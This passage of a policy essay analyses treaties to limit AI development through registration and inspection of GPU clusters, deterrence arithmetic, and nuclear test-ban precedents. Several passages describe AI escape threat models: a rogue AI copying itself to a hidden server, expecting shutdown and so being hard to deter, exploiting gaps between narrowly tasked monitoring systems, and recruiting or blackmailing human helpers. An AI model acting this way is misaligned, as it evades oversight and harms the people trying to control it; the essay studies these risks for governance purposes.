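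Such limits have precedents. A 1946 US law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and in 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed to avoid certain especially dangerous experiments with DNA. These precedents are of limited use, since someone who learns how a nuclear weapon works still needs rare materials to build one. Whether the secrecy law is constitutional is also unsettled. The question might have reached the Supreme Court in 1979, when a magazine planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

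Scher and colleagues support the treaty, but they warn that work on a new kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware, and that some progress may be impossible to stop. Their estimate of 5,000 people also leaves out most of those who could contribute. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A leaked method is also worse than a smuggled chip, because it can reduce the number of chips everyone needs, while the chip adds only to one owner's cluster.

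Other critics argue that countries outside the treaty would continue the research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that this could shrink the clusters needed for dangerous work, and that even a few emigrating researchers could help such a country considerably. It proposes that member countries make it illegal for their citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere, deny chips to countries outside the treaty, and pay former AI researchers to do safer work. Without many chips, the team argues, a country would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing. This argument is plausible for methods that researchers must test in very large training runs, but weaker for methods of shrinking existing models, which they can test on the same few chips that run the model.

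AI systems could also do some of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues say that checking that a finished model is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research, is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to make much difference. If models become capable enough, interviewing researchers will reveal less, because one person with a model could do work that used to take a team.

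Supporters of a slowdown are more optimistic about known facilities. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, where they could question employees and examine equipment. It says that hiding an unapproved training run there would be about as hard as hiding a plane's takeoff from air-traffic control. The article concludes that a slowdown is already technically possible and that the open question is political will. That may be right for large training runs at known sites, but inspectors there would not see someone running a copied model on one server elsewhere.

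### Using AI to police AI

The sceptic in the 2023 argument expected monitoring to fail eventually unless progress in both chips and software stopped first. Defence would then depend on larger and more capable AI systems, well aligned with human interests and closely supervised in secure data centers. These would find smaller rogue systems and their human helpers, and limit the damage.

This proposal does not require finding every small cluster. If governments controlled nearly all the world's chips, the defenders could have thousands or millions of times as much computing power as a system on one server. They could repair software, watch for attacks and investigate crimes without knowing where the server was.

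The plan depends on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The sceptic accepted this and saw a race to solve alignment before a dangerous model fits on hardware that nobody can monitor. The engineer who favoured registration suggested avoiding the problem by splitting police work into thousands of narrow tasks. Each AI system would see too little of the whole to betray anyone, and other systems and people would check its work.

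The sceptic, who had led a team at Google building software out of many small parts, doubted that this would work. The sceptic argued that police work needs flexibility and that a rogue system could exploit the gaps between narrow tasks. People might not learn that the arrangement was inadequate until it failed to catch a rogue system. If it succeeded, the sceptic would count that as at least partly solving alignment.

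Scher and colleagues object that defenders can lose even when they have better AI. Like Puri, they suggest that attack may be much easier than defence with biological weapons. They add that even where defenders would eventually win, as in hacking, serious attacks could come before the defenders had repaired every important system. An advantage in computing power therefore helps more against some threats than others.

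The two plans also conflict over training. Defenders more capable than today's models would require training runs that MIRI's agreement prohibits. The agreement would allow people to keep using existing models for defence, and its restrictions would end once alignment research had a record of success over several years. Both sides therefore treat hardware monitoring as a way to gain time, but they disagree about whether developers should keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

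### How likely detection must be to deter cheating

A treaty does not have to catch every violator if the risk of being caught persuades most people not to try. Parshall uses a standard condition from the theory of inspections. A rational party cheats if the expected penalty is smaller than the expected gain:

P × penalty < (1 − P) × gain

Here P is the chance of being caught. Rearranged, the condition says that cheating pays when P is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

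Suppose a company expects to make $50 million from an unregistered cluster, and would lose $50 million in fines and equipment if caught. Cheating pays if the chance of being caught is below 50 ÷ (50 + 50), or 50%. For a hidden 32-chip cluster, 30,000 random inspections a year for two years would give a 57% chance of detection if no visit failed, just enough to deter the company. With the same penalty, deterrence would require a 91% chance of detection if the expected gain were $500 million, and 99% if it were $5 billion.

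That last step is expensive if inspectors often miss what they are looking for. If they miss a cluster on half of their visits to its host, they would have to visit every possible host almost seven times to have a 99% chance of finding it. The government could raise the penalty instead. With a 57% chance of detection, a penalty of $3.8 billion would cancel out an expected gain of $5 billion, but a company worth $100 million could not pay it.

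The condition also assumes that a cheater who is caught gains nothing. This is reasonable for a training run that inspectors stop before it produces a useful model, but a hosted model can earn money or do damage from its first day. If the owner keeps the gain even when caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever P × penalty is less than the gain. In the first example, certain detection would only cancel the gain, and in the other two, even certain detection would leave the owner with a net gain.

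Parshall stresses that deterrence depends on what the cheat expects to gain, whether or not that is realistic. Someone who believes a secret AI project will bring enormous wealth or power needs a much stronger deterrent than someone who expects it to fail. People who think superintelligence is safe may be the hardest to deter, because the risk of catastrophe does not discourage them.

### Private groups, governments and AI systems

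A private group is probably the easiest violator to deter. Courts can fine or imprison its members, and the authorities can use electricity records they trust, which Parshall's analysis requires. The main exception is a group whose members care more about their goal than about avoiding prison.

A cheating government controls the electricity records, police and airspace that inspectors would normally rely on. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and each needs the unanimous consent of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, although the other would probably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

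Under the draft, penalties for a government start with sanctions and could extend to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. However, a threat of war over a suspected server room might not be credible.

Governments also have less reason to hide very small clusters. The agreement would let them run existing models openly in monitored data centers, and a secret project to build superintelligence would currently need thousands of chips. So if hosting a model takes fewer GPUs, the difficulty of controlling private violators increases more than the difficulty of controlling governments. That would change if the number of GPUs needed for training also fell to tens.

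An AI system that had copied itself to a hidden server might have little to lose. It cannot go to prison, and the worst penalty would probably be deletion. If it expected people to shut it down or replace it anyway, the penalty would be close to zero and gain ÷ (gain + penalty) would be close to 1, so only near-certain detection would deter it. The 2023 proposal to bar an attacking model from every data center might restrain a model with many authorised copies, if it cared what happened to them.

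A rogue system's human helpers would be easier to influence than the system itself. The sceptic expected these helpers to be allies, dupes and victims of blackmail. Allies can weigh the penalty against the gain, like any other cheat. A penalty will not deter dupes, because they do not know they are breaking a rule, but they also have no reason to keep the site secret. Blackmail victims might report the server if the authorities offered them protection. MIRI's draft partly provides this through anonymous reporting and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

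### How much uncertainty governments will accept

Governments have to decide how large a chance of missing a violation they will accept, because no formula can determine it. Parshall calls this choice of a detection target largely a political decision. The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 are an example of how such a decision can be made.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

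The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and they disagreed about more than the number of inspections. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspections, so countries could keep developing nuclear weapons by testing underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of those tests, but a treaty banning all tests was not signed until 1996.

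Scher and colleagues mention the 1963 partial nuclear test ban as a precedent for starting with the largest clusters and adding smaller ones as inspectors improve. The comparison is reasonable while a regime is being set up, but less so for its final form. Governments could tolerate some undetected underground tests because one more test did not cause a disaster. If a dangerous model can run on 10 GPUs, a treaty that leaves out small clusters permits what it is supposed to prevent. Inspectors may also have less time to improve, since 33 years passed between the partial test ban and the complete one, while N could fall a hundredfold in as little as two.

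Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other but could continue them. Even this would be attractive only if neither side expected a temporary lead to become permanent, because a country that expected a lasting advantage would lose by warning its rival. The same problem arises in the deterrence condition, where a larger expected gain makes cheating harder to prevent.

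Better monitoring may not make agreement easier. Daley argues that each measure that gives one side more assurance may expose more of the other side's secrets. If negotiators limit what inspectors can see, some uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents can cite that uncertainty to demand more access. A lower registration threshold would make this worse, because inspectors looking for a few chips would have to enter far more factories, laboratories and military sites than if they were looking for thousands.
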